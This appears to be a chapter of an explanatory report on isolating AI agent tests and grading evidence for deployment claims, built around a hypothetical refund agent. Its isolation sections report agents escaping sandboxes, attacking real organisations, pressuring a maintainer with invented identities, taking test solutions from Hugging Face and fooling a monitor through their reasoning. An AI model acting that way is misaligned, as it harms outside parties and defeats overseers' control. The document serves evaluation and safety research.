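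Repeatability also conflicts with keeping a test up to date. A frozen copy of the shop's database lets evaluators compare two versions of the agent on identical orders, but the copy becomes less like the real shop every week. Evaluators can reduce this conflict by keeping the frozen copy for comparisons and making a new one each month to estimate the current failure rate, though this takes more work. They still can't repeat a live event that nobody recorded in detail, such as a bank's response during an outage.

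Free human choices set a firmer limit on repeating a test. Suppose a customer can react to each of the agent's messages in four equally likely ways. A particular sequence of five reactions then occurs about once in 1,024 conversations, so the shop is unlikely to see it again soon. If the same customer goes through the dispute again, she already knows how it ended. A simulated customer can repeat the sequence exactly, but only because evaluators or a model chose the reactions.

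If the shop needs only an average, it can get around this by randomly assigning real customers to one of two versions of the agent and comparing the rates of unjustified refunds. With enough customers, the groups will be similar and the difference in rates will show the effect of the version, although the shop still has to find out which refunds were unjustified. But it can't learn how one customer's dispute would have gone with the other version, because a customer who repeated the dispute would already have been through it once.

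## How does isolating a test change what it shows?

In a live trial, the refund agent has access to real customers and real money. Evaluators usually restrict some of that access when they test an unreleased agent, because they don't yet know what the agent would do with it. *Isolation* means the limits that keep a test from affecting systems and people outside it. These limits also remove parts of the deployment setting, which can make an agent look safer or more dangerous than it is.

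### Limits on tools, host and network

In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the software and guidance it uses to test agents that write and run their own code. The model runs outside the isolated environment, or sandbox, and a separate program sends the model's commands into it. The guidance distinguishes three kinds of isolation: limits on the agent's tools, on its access to the host (the computer that runs the sandbox), and on its access to the network.

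| Limit | What the refund shop might lose | How that can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The payment tool, if the agent may only draft refunds | The agent can't pay twice, so the test can't reveal that it would |
| Host | Other files on the shop's server, such as an employee's saved password | Nobody learns whether the agent would use the password |
| Network | The bank, the courier and the live website | The agent can't check a delivery, so it has to guess, refuse or find a way around |

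AISI decides case by case how strict the limits should be. To limit access to the host, for example, evaluators can choose between a container and a virtual machine. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that containers share the core of the host's operating system, while a virtual machine has its own and can't reach the host's programs or files outside its boundaries.

Stricter limits rule out more tasks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, has a strict setting in its testing software that requires explicit exceptions for internet access, graphics processors, and web searches run by the model's provider. If a task requires an agent to train a small model on a graphics processor, the agent will fail without that exception, however capable it is.

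A missing connection can also produce a perfect safety score. Suppose the agent never pays a refund without a delivery record, and the courier's tracking service is unreachable throughout the test. The agent makes no unjustified refunds, but it also turns away every honest customer whose parcel is lost. Evaluators can detect this by including customers who deserve a refund and checking whether the agent can pay them.

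Impossible tasks can have the opposite effect and lead to misconduct. Anthropic (2026) describes a security test in which the agent's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The agent could no longer finish its task and went on to attack computers unrelated to the test. When researchers replayed the run with a command that let the agent end the task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of finding that the target was gone. When they replayed it from a later point, where the agent was already considering whether its surroundings were real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. So the attack happened partly because the agent had no way to end the task. In a real shop, the refund agent could hand cases it can't resolve to an employee.

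### Real access or an artificial world

An unreleased agent with real access can cause the harm that evaluators want to predict, but without that access, its environment is artificial. This trade-off is especially difficult in security tests because real attackers use the internet. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a post by Irregular, which runs security tests for AI developers, argues that scenarios without internet access can therefore lose fidelity.

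In July 2026, UK AISI tested agents with open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In this *capture the flag* exercise, the agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

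Nine of those ten runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times. Some agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left online, so the runs weren't independent, and nine in 43 isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model misbehaves in such tests. A closed network would have prevented all this, but AISI wouldn't have learned that the model was capable of it.

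Evaluators can try to get some of the benefits of real access with less risk, for example by giving the agent read-only access, which lets it look things up but not change them. But the real data may then contradict the simulated results of the agent's own actions. Suppose the refund agent reads real bank records, while its payments go to a simulated ledger. It pays a customer, checks the bank, finds no payment and pays again. The test caused the double payment, since in deployment the bank would have shown the first one. Read-only access can also do harm, because some websites cancel an order or confirm a request as soon as someone opens a link.

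A substitute service avoids the contradiction if it handles both reading and writing. A mock bank can record the agent's payment and show it when the agent checks. But the mock bank would still have to imitate delays and rejections that depend on other banks.

Evaluators can also allow only certain websites. AISI is now building finer network controls into its simulated networks. But a list of permitted sites may be too crude. Programmers also download tools from GitHub, where an agent submitted the harmful code, so evaluators would need to allow downloads while blocking posts. For payments, the shop could let the agent make real transfers between two of its own accounts. The bank's delays and errors would then be real without putting anyone else's money at risk, though the customers would still be simulated.

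### Broken boundaries and open ones

A substitute service that connects to the outside world can become a way out. OpenAI ran an internal security test in an environment that was meant to be closed, where the agents' only network access was to a service for installing software packages. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in this service, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to get the test's solutions.

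Other agents reached real organisations without breaking out of their test environment. In tests that Irregular built for several AI developers, the agents had internet access by mistake. The evaluators had told the agents they had none, and didn't know this was false.

Anthropic discovered the problem when it reviewed 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three real organisations in six of these runs. In four of the six, the models attacked the same company, whose name resembled that of the fictional target. In another run, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

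The review missed some runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

OpenAI (2026) reported a related case in which Irregular told its model that it had no internet access, but the model exploited a real website with the same name as the fictional target. Irregular says it usually checks such names but missed this little-known site.

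Irregular traces the public disclosures to a single test scenario, but Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. The two may be counting differently. The Record notes that Irregular didn't give a total number of incidents, so outsiders can't easily resolve the discrepancy.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but this isn't the chance that an agent will attack a real system when it finds one. According to Irregular, agents stayed inside the simulated network in the vast majority of runs, so most probably never found a real system. To estimate that chance, evaluators would need to count the runs in which an agent found a real system, including those in which it left the system alone.

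### What did the agents believe?

In July, Anthropic said the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise. In September, it concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had said about their beliefs. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue.

To examine this, Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of the runs with edited evidence. One set of replays started just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. When the researchers added stronger signs that the internet was real, the model said in about 88% of replays that its target might be real, up from 11%. It still took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, roughly as often as before. When a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model stopped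 pursuing its original route. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. But when the researchers added a notice to the company's system saying that access was not permitted, the share of replays in which the model interacted with the system fell from 69% to 23%. An explicit prohibition in the instructions reduced the share to zero.

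If an agent attacks while saying that everything is simulated, the attack is therefore uncertain evidence of what the agent would do if it knew the stakes were real. It may make the agent look more dangerous than it is, since clear statements stopped both models from continuing as before. But evaluators can't dismiss it as a harmless misunderstanding, because Mythos 5 often continued when it had good reason to doubt that it was in a simulation. The replays don't resolve this uncertainty, because a Claude model invented the tool responses in the longer ones, and all of them started from histories that already contained many of the agent's own actions.

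Anthropic also built new simulated tests based on the incidents. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, two newer models. The newer models took such actions only after their output had correctly described the environment as simulated. That doesn't necessarily mean they would behave well whenever they thought the stakes were real.

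This doesn't follow if an agent's stated belief is partly an excuse for what it is about to do. Suppose the refund agent is inclined to pay an unjustified refund in 30 out of 100 test conversations, and each time it first writes "this is only a test shop". If evaluators sort the conversations by stated belief, they find a bad refund in all 30 conversations where the agent wrote this and in none of the other 70. The agent seems perfectly reliable when it thinks the customer is real. But if it would find another excuse in a real shop, it might still make 30 bad refunds per 100 conversations.

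A released agent could also mistake real customers for simulated ones. Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards assuming they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because many of their training environments are simulations. If so, evaluators need to know how an agent behaves when it mistakes a real situation for a simulated one.

### Establishing what the environment was

To interpret a run, evaluators need to know how the environment was configured, which may differ from what they told the agent. Before each run, they can try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox and confirm that the attempt fails. They should do this from every machine the agent can use, because in one of Anthropic's incidents the agent reached the internet through its target machines, and a check of its own machine might have found nothing wrong.

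Irregular plans to recheck fictional names before each run, because someone may register a matching web address after the test is designed. AISI is adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. In some of its runs, faulty instructions had led agents to conclude that they could succeed only by going beyond the task's limits. But some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions, so the faulty instructions don't fully explain the incident.

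A check at the start of a test can't show whether the environment will stay isolated. OpenAI dates its agents' first escape to 8 July, so a check on 7 July could have found the intended settings in place. Evaluators therefore also need a continuous log of network traffic, stored where the agent can't change it, and a monitor that can stop a run. AISI had no monitor built for its test, but its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began.

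A monitor needs information about the environment that doesn't come from the model it is monitoring. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

A commentary in SC Media, a security publication, recommends keeping a dated record of every run. The record should include the version of the test environment, the network rules actually in force, the list of targets, and the settings of the model and its safeguards. It should also show whether other customers shared the environment and where the evidence is stored. A contractual promise of isolation can't replace this record, because the promise may be false.

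Suppose the shop discovers in December that its mock bank was connected to the real one for a week in October. If it has dated records, it can identify the 400 affected runs out of 5,000, look for real payments, and recalculate its results without those runs. Without them, it has to treat all 5,000 runs as doubtful. The 400 runs may still be evidence of how the agent behaves when its instructions are wrong, if the shop also kept the instructions and a record of what the agent could see.

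## How are the three measures combined to judge a claim about deployment?

Singh and colleagues limit a claim to the grade of the weakest evidence it depends on. Even with dated records of every test run, a shop will probably have uneven evidence for a claim about real customers. For example, the evaluators may control and record the test very well while their simulated customers behave unlike real ones. An average would hide this problem, because better logs don't make the simulated customers more lifelike.

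### Grading the evidence

The procedure starts with an exact statement of the deployment claim. Reviewers then list every dimension whose failure alone would invalidate the argument for that claim. They choose from the paper's fifteen dimensions, which include controllability, observability and several kinds of fidelity. Next, they grade the evidence for each listed dimension.

| Grade | What it means | Example for simulated customers |
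|---|---|---|
| Strong | Documented measurements, with records that others can review | The shop compared simulated and real customers on the behaviour that affects refunds, and kept the data |
| Moderate | Documented and plausible, but validation or records are incomplete | The comparison left out customers who write in a second language |
| Weak | Partial or indirect evidence, or evidence that misses important deployment conditions | A few employees found the transcripts convincing |
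| Absent | The necessary evidence doesn't exist | Nobody compared them |
| Unclear | Too little public information to tell | A supplier built the customers and won't explain how it checked them |

Reviewers shouldn't raise or lower an Unclear grade on intuition. When they judge a claim, however, they count an Unclear grade as Absent, so a supplier gains nothing by keeping weak evidence secret.

The claim's grade can't be higher than the lowest grade on the list. With the grades in the order Absent < Weak < Moderate < Strong, the rule is

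L(D) = min e(d) over all d in Rel(D)

Here D is the deployment claim, Rel(D) is the list of necessary dimensions, e(d) is the grade for dimension d, and L(D) is the highest grade the claim can have.

### The refund agent's grade

The shop claims that its agent pays an unjustified refund in fewer than 3 in 1,000 real conversations. Suppose it has this evidence before launch:

| Dimension | Evidence | Grade |
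|---|---|---|
| Controllability | Evaluators can set orders, customers' stories and payment faults, and kept every scenario file | Strong |
| Observability | The ledger, tool calls and true order history are complete and agree with each other | Strong |
| Fidelity of the customers | Employees read some transcripts and found them convincing | Weak |
| Timing | Payment delays match a month of real ones, but not those during an outage | Moderate |
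| Attacks and faults | Staged frauds copy known cases, but nobody has looked for new ones | Moderate |
| Transfer | An earlier agent had similar refund rates in the test and in real use, but the comparison was small | Moderate |

The lowest grade is Weak, so the claim can't be better than Weak. This would still be true if the shop had spent a month improving its logs from Moderate to Strong. The shop would do better to spend that month comparing its simulated customers with real ones. If this raised the simulated customers' grade to Moderate, the cap on the claim would rise to Moderate too. Four dimensions would then share the lowest grade, and the shop would have to improve all four to reach Strong.

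A company launching its first agent has no earlier agent to compare it with, so its transfer evidence is graded Absent. Any claim that depends on transfer is then also graded Absent, however good the rest of the test is. This rule is harsh, but it gives the company a reason to run a small supervised trial before making such a claim.

The shop can also make a narrower claim, such as "this version paid 2 unjustified refunds in these 2,100 recorded conversations". This claim depends on complete records but not on lifelike customers, so its grade can be Strong. A more useful claim is that the agent doesn't pay twice after a payment timeout. That depends on the timing, the faults and how well they transfer to real use, so its grade could be Moderate, as long as customers' behaviour has little influence on what the agent does after a timeout.

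### Driving, water, web and robot tests

Singh and colleagues apply the rule to four examples in which someone draws too broad a conclusion from a good test result.

In the driving example, a program does well in the CARLA simulator, and its developers conclude that it can drive safely in a city. They can script traffic and weather and move scenarios to other tools, so controllability and scenario portability are Strong. World fidelity is Moderate. Timing and transfer are Weak because the developers haven't measured delays on the car's own hardware or compared the results with real driving. The cap is therefore Weak. The developers can still claim that the program handled the recorded scenarios. To check future versions on the same scenarios, they also need reproducibility, which is only Moderate if they haven't kept all the maps and software versions.

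The water example uses SWaT, a physical water-treatment testbed with real controllers and instruments. A program detects attacks on SWaT, and its developers conclude that it would protect another plant. Observability, containment and the realism of the network are Strong. Attack coverage and transfer are Weak because the other plant may have a different layout and give attackers different ways in. A claim only about the detector's performance on SWaT avoids this problem, but it still requires accurate records of when each attack took place.

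The web example is closest to the refund agent. An agent completes tasks in WebArena, which hosts working web applications on the researchers' own servers, and in ToolSandbox, whose simulated tools keep track of changes, and someone concludes that it is safe to use with real accounts. The test can have Strong observability and reproducibility, but it contains no evidence that permission limits would hold on a real account. That dimension is rated Absent, so the cap is also Absent. If the test also leaves out hidden instructions from attackers and irreversible actions, the evidence on those points is Weak. The test supports the claim that the agent can complete these tasks with the permissions it had in the test.

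In the last example, a model turns camera images and instructions into movements of a robot arm. It succeeds in a large simulation and in paired tests like those for SIMPLER, and its developers want to deploy it beside people. Control, observability and the number of runs are Strong. The paired tests give Moderate evidence that comparisons on ordinary tasks hold on real robots. But the developers haven't checked the force of contact or the delay before each movement, so the evidence on both is Weak. Attack coverage is also Weak if they haven't tested whether an object in view can trigger harmful behaviour that someone hid in the model. The cap is Weak, and running more simulated tasks won't raise it.

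In all four examples, evaluators can control their tests or record them well, but no cap is above Weak. The examples illustrate the rule but don't validate it, because Singh and colleagues graded set-ups from descriptions and ran no new experiments.

Their wider comparison of eleven families of test environment shows a similar pattern, with no family Strong in world fidelity, mechanical realism or transfer. A deployment claim that needs any of these three dimensions can therefore get no more than a Moderate grade from the typical evidence in these families. Security testbeds, the family that includes SWaT, were Strong in six dimensions but Weak in transfer. A narrower claim may not need world fidelity, mechanical realism or transfer. For example, a benchmark can measure how quickly a model runs on a small chip without showing that the whole device is safe. The comparison has no separate family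 for software agents, so the shop can't look up a typical grade for its kind of test.

### Adding a safeguard

Sometimes the shop can support a claim more easily by changing the system. Suppose it adds a simple program that blocks a second payment for the same order. The claim that customers never get paid twice then depends mainly on this program, and much less on how the language model reacts to an impatient customer.

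The shop still has to test the safeguard. If the new program checks the ledger before a payment appears there, it will make the same mistake as the agent in the logging example. Singh and colleagues similarly warn that if a robot's safety monitor depends on the same deceivable sensor as the robot, that sensor still has to be tested, and that a stop command can arrive too late. Adding a safeguard therefore changes which dimensions matter but doesn't automatically raise any grade.

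It also covers only part of the original claim. The program won't block an agent from paying one refund to a convincing liar, because that is only one payment.

### Who chooses the grades and the dimensions?

Reviewers may disagree about whether evidence is Moderate or Weak. Singh and colleagues assigned the grades for the eleven families themselves. They avoided numerical scores because these would suggest more precision than the evidence usually supports. They published their criteria, reasons and sources so that others can re-examine the grades, but this doesn't show how often independent reviewers would agree.

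The list of necessary dimensions may matter more than the grades. If the shop leaves the fidelity of its customers off the list, the cap rises from Weak to Moderate without any new evidence. Singh and colleagues want reviewers to derive the list from an analysis of hazards and threats, follow any applicable standards, and write down their reasons. Reviewers are not allowed to remove a dimension just because its grade is inconvenient. For cars and industrial plants, safety standards determine part of the list. The refund shop has much more freedom, so it would be wise to decide on its list before it sees the grades.

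How finely reviewers divide the evidence also matters. The shop copied its test orders from real ones, so the orders are much more realistic than the customers. If reviewers graded the two together, they might settle on Moderate and miss how much less realistic the customers are. Singh and colleagues grade timing, networks and mechanical response separately for this reason.

The definition of a necessary dimension also has a gap when either of two kinds of evidence would be enough. Suppose reviewers would accept either a comparison of simulated and real customers or a large comparison of refund rates in the test and in real use. Losing one of these wouldn't invalidate the argument, so neither is necessary, and the rule, read literally, leaves both off the list. The cap then stays the same even if the shop has neither. Reviewers can fix this by treating the two as one item and giving it the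 better grade.

This would raise the shop's cap to Moderate, because the transfer evidence is Moderate. But similar refund rates can be a coincidence if too few lies cancel out too many timeouts. Reviewers who worry about this have a good reason to require both kinds of evidence, which brings the cap back to Weak. The formula doesn't determine which of these rules is right.

### What a minimum leaves out

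An agent can fail when two conditions occur together even if every dimension is rated Strong, because the combination may never have been tested. Suppose the shop tests impatient customers with a payment tool that responds at once, and tests slow payments with patient customers. The agent does well in both tests. In real use, an impatient customer writes again while a payment is pending, and the agent treats the message as a new request and pays twice.

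Singh and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give the example of an accurate model of a machine connected to the wrong clock. They say that Strong grades don't prove the evidence is sufficient as a whole, and that reviewers must address interactions when they write the argument for the claim. That is a fair limit on the rule, but a manager who reads only the grade will miss the discussion of interactions, which is the most important part of the argument here.

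A minimum also doesn't reflect how many dimensions are Weak. A claim with one Weak dimension has the same cap as a claim with six, although the second usually takes much more work to repair.

This is easier to see with probabilities, although the grades themselves aren't probabilities. Suppose an argument needs n assumptions to hold, and assumption i holds with probability pᵢ. Then

max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ min pᵢ

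The right-hand side shows why a minimum works as a cap, since an argument can't be more secure than its least secure necessary assumption. But it can be much less secure. If five assumptions each hold with probability 90%, the chance that all five hold can be anywhere from 50% to 90%, and it is about 59% if they are independent.

Singh and colleagues say that the rule gives neither a probability of safety nor a lower limit on reliability. The cap concerns what the test has shown, so an agent whose claim is only Weak may be safe, but the shop doesn't yet have the evidence to know.

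The rule also relies on honest records. If a test shop's simulated customers limit its grade, forging excellent logs won't raise it. Someone would have to forge the comparison with real customers or quietly drop customers from the list of dimensions. Reviewers therefore need to check the list as well as the records.

### NASA's separate factors

Engineers can report each grade separately, without an overall grade. Blattnig and Green's *Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations* presents a scale that came out of NASA's work on a standard for simulations. For each element of a simulation's credibility, the scale distinguishes the rigour a project requires from the rigour it has achieved.

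NASA's original 2008 standard used eight factors, each with five levels from 0 to 4:

- **Development:** whether programmers implemented the model correctly, and whether it matches the real thing.
- **Use:** the quality of the input data, the uncertainty of the results, and how much the results change when the assumptions do.
- **Supporting evidence:** the model's track record, the management of the project, and the qualifications of the people involved.

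Level 0 meant insufficient evidence. Engineers also had to give the decision-maker their best estimate, its uncertainty and any caveats. If they had no estimate of the uncertainty, they had to say so.

For the refund agent, such a report would state that the agent made 2 unjustified refunds in 2,100 test conversations and give the range of test rates compatible with that result. It would warn that nobody had compared the simulated customers with real ones, and then list the separate grades. A manager would learn much more from this than from the word "Weak".

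The separation of required and achieved rigour suggests a more flexible rule than a plain minimum. If r(d) is the grade that reviewers require for dimension d, the claim passes when

e(d) ≥ r(d) for every necessary dimension d

The shop could require Strong evidence for observability but accept Moderate evidence for timing if payment delays cause few wrong refunds. The shop would have to justify each requirement, so people could argue about the requirements instead.

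According to ESRD, an engineering-software company, the current version of NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) requires engineers to report credibility in two categories, the simulation's capability and its results, still on a scale of 0 to 4. ESRD says that NASA recommends spider charts, which show each score as a distance from the centre and join the points into a shape.

Readers shouldn't judge these charts by the size of the shape. With six factors and scores r₁ to r₆ in order around the chart, the area is

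½ sin 60° × (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₆ + r₆r₁)

Suppose three factors score 4 and three score 0. The area is about 14 if the three high scores are next to each other and 0 if they alternate with the zeros, although the evidence is the same.

Grading each factor separately doesn't show which factors matter. In *Dimensions of Credibility in Models and Simulations*, Steele reports that NASA's eight factors turned out to cover only one aspect of credibility. Engineers also have to establish whether a simulation suits its intended use.

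### Stating known differences

Hsu and colleagues combine a minimum with more detail about the test. Their Agent Reliability Profile is a document about one agent as a particular bank uses it. It describes how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may take and which safeguards surround it. Each of these four parts gets an assurance level:

- **Level 1:** the bank describes the agent from its own documents and settings, without testing it.
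- **Level 2:** the bank tests the agent in its own environment.
- **Level 3:** an independent assessor runs the tests.

The Profile shows all four levels and uses the lowest as the headline. Singh and colleagues propose a similar rule, but the Profile's levels describe who tested the agent, if anyone did, rather than how closely the test resembled real use. An independent assessor could follow every procedure and still test the agent with customers who give up after one refusal.

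Hsu and colleagues cover resemblance in a separate statement. Each result has to say how closely the test matched the deployment in its tools, data, policies, permissions, response times, failures and population, and list any known differences. For the refund agent, the list might include these:

| Known difference | Likely effect on the measured rate of unjustified refunds |
|---|---|
| Simulated customers give up sooner than real ones | Too low |
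| Employees review refunds above 100 euros in real use, but not in the test | Too high |
| The mock bank never rejects a payment | Unknown |

A reader who cares about persistent fraudsters can see from the statement that the test provides little evidence about them, which the single grade Weak would not have shown. But the statement can include only differences that somebody has noticed. If every test order had a number divisible by seven and nobody knew, the statement would omit that difference. The reader also has to decide how much the differences matter in total.

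The Profile sets minimum conditions that good average results can't offset. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that drafts reports on suspicious transactions must never invent a fact. If the agent breaks any such condition, the bank can't issue the Profile.

A Profile also expires. The paper's two worked examples are valid for one month, or until the bank materially changes the model, the tools or the safeguards. Any grade for the refund agent needs a similar limit, because a supplier may replace the model a week after the test. Some changes may require repeating only part of the test. For example, the shop's comparison of simulated and real customers isn't outdated by a new payment tool.

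The proposal is a working draft, and Hsu and colleagues plan to test it on real agents. They want to know whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words, and which parts of a Profile best predict real incidents. Until the second question is answered, a high level shows that a bank followed a careful process, but not how often its agent will fail.

### Forecasts as a check

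If the refund agent launches with a Weak grade and causes no trouble, the grade may still have been right, because the evidence could have been weak even though the agent was good. This makes it hard to learn from experience whether reviewers grade well. Numerical forecasts like those of Williams and colleagues don't have this problem, because evaluators can compare each one with the actual rate after release.

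The shop can use the accuracy of its past forecasts to judge how much to trust the next one. Suppose its forecasts for ten earlier versions of the agent were all within a factor of two of the real rate. If it forecasts 1 unjustified refund per 1,000 conversations for the new version, the real rate is probably no more than 2, which is within the limit of 3. A forecast of 2 would be too high, because the real rate could be 4.

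If the new version is like a random draw from the same series as the other ten, there is a 1 in 11 chance that its forecast has the largest error so far. The record doesn't show how large that error could be, but the 21-fold miss in ChatGPT suggests it could be very large. A version with new abilities also may not resemble the earlier ones at all.

Forecasts also can't replace the other methods before a first launch, when there is no record to check. They work best as evidence for the transfer dimension. The shop can use the minimum to decide what to repair next, show managers the separate grades and known differences, and, after release, use the forecast to check whether its judgement was sound.

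### What official guidance asks for

Public bodies increasingly want tests to represent actual use, although they say less about how to weigh the evidence. The most detailed advice on test environments comes from Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends that evaluators reproduce the conditions of real use in several respects:

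- **Access:** evaluators reach the system in the same way as its users, with the same tools, safeguards and filters.
- **Memory:** the test includes earlier interactions that could affect what the system does.
- **Tools:** the system connects to its tools as it does in real use, and the test reproduces their outputs faithfully.
- **Isolation:** the test doesn't affect live systems in unexpected ways.
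- **Test cases:** the tasks match the system's purpose, cover the relevant topics, failures and levels of difficulty, and include both harmless and malicious users.

Evaluators often have to invent some of the test cases. The institute advises starting from good examples, varying them, and checking the results with experts and against real user logs. For the refund shop, this would mean comparing the simulated customers' messages with real ones, but it lacks that evidence.

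For observability, the guidance also recommends checking both the outcome and how the system reached it, and comparing what an agent did with what it says it did. One of its examples of a failure is a customer-service system that processes the wrong refund or falsely claims to have taken an action.

Singapore AISI doesn't set a general pass mark, because acceptable risk depends on the use. It suggests that evaluators decide which failures they won't accept at all, then fix and retest the system until those failures are gone. For other failures, they can compare the system with an earlier version, a similar product or a person doing the same job. If the shop retests only the conversations that failed, it may fix those and leave similar ones broken, so it also needs new test cases.

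The guidance has no equivalent of the weakest-link rule, so a team that follows every recommendation except the one about realistic users has to decide for itself how much weight to give its result. The institute also notes that results from different deployments are hard to compare, and calls for shared reporting standards.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a framework for managing AI risks and guidance on testing. Singh and colleagues conclude from NIST's work on testing that evaluators should define what each metric measures and state its validity, uncertainty and the use it applies to. They should also record where the test scenarios came from and how independent the evaluators were. Hsu and colleagues point out that the risk framework contains no metric or threshold for an agent's reliability, so a company can comply with it without knowing how reliable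 its agent is. They also cite NIST's report AI 800-4 on the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after release, such as detecting gradual changes and collecting logs from several places.

The European Union's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI systems under official supervision. A *sandbox* here is a legal arrangement, not necessarily software. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* explains that companies may use documentation from a sandbox to help show that they comply with the Act. In May 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to give member states until August 2027 to set up their sandboxes, a year later than planned. When they agreed, only one of the 27 member states had a sandbox in operation.

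Supervision doesn't make a test realistic. Singh and colleagues graded regulatory sandboxes Strong for governance but Absent in nine technical dimensions, including world fidelity and transfer. A supervised company still needs a separate technical test, which determines how informative the sandbox documents are.

Singh and colleagues also compared the evidence that existing standards and laws require. They found general requirements for validating models and documenting tests, but no dedicated common format for reporting paired results from a test and from real use. Such a format would have to record the conditions in both settings, how the evaluators adjusted the test to match real use, and the differences that remained. Without one, even if the refund shop runs a careful comparison, an outside reviewer may be unable to tell whether the two refund rates came from the same version of the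 agent.
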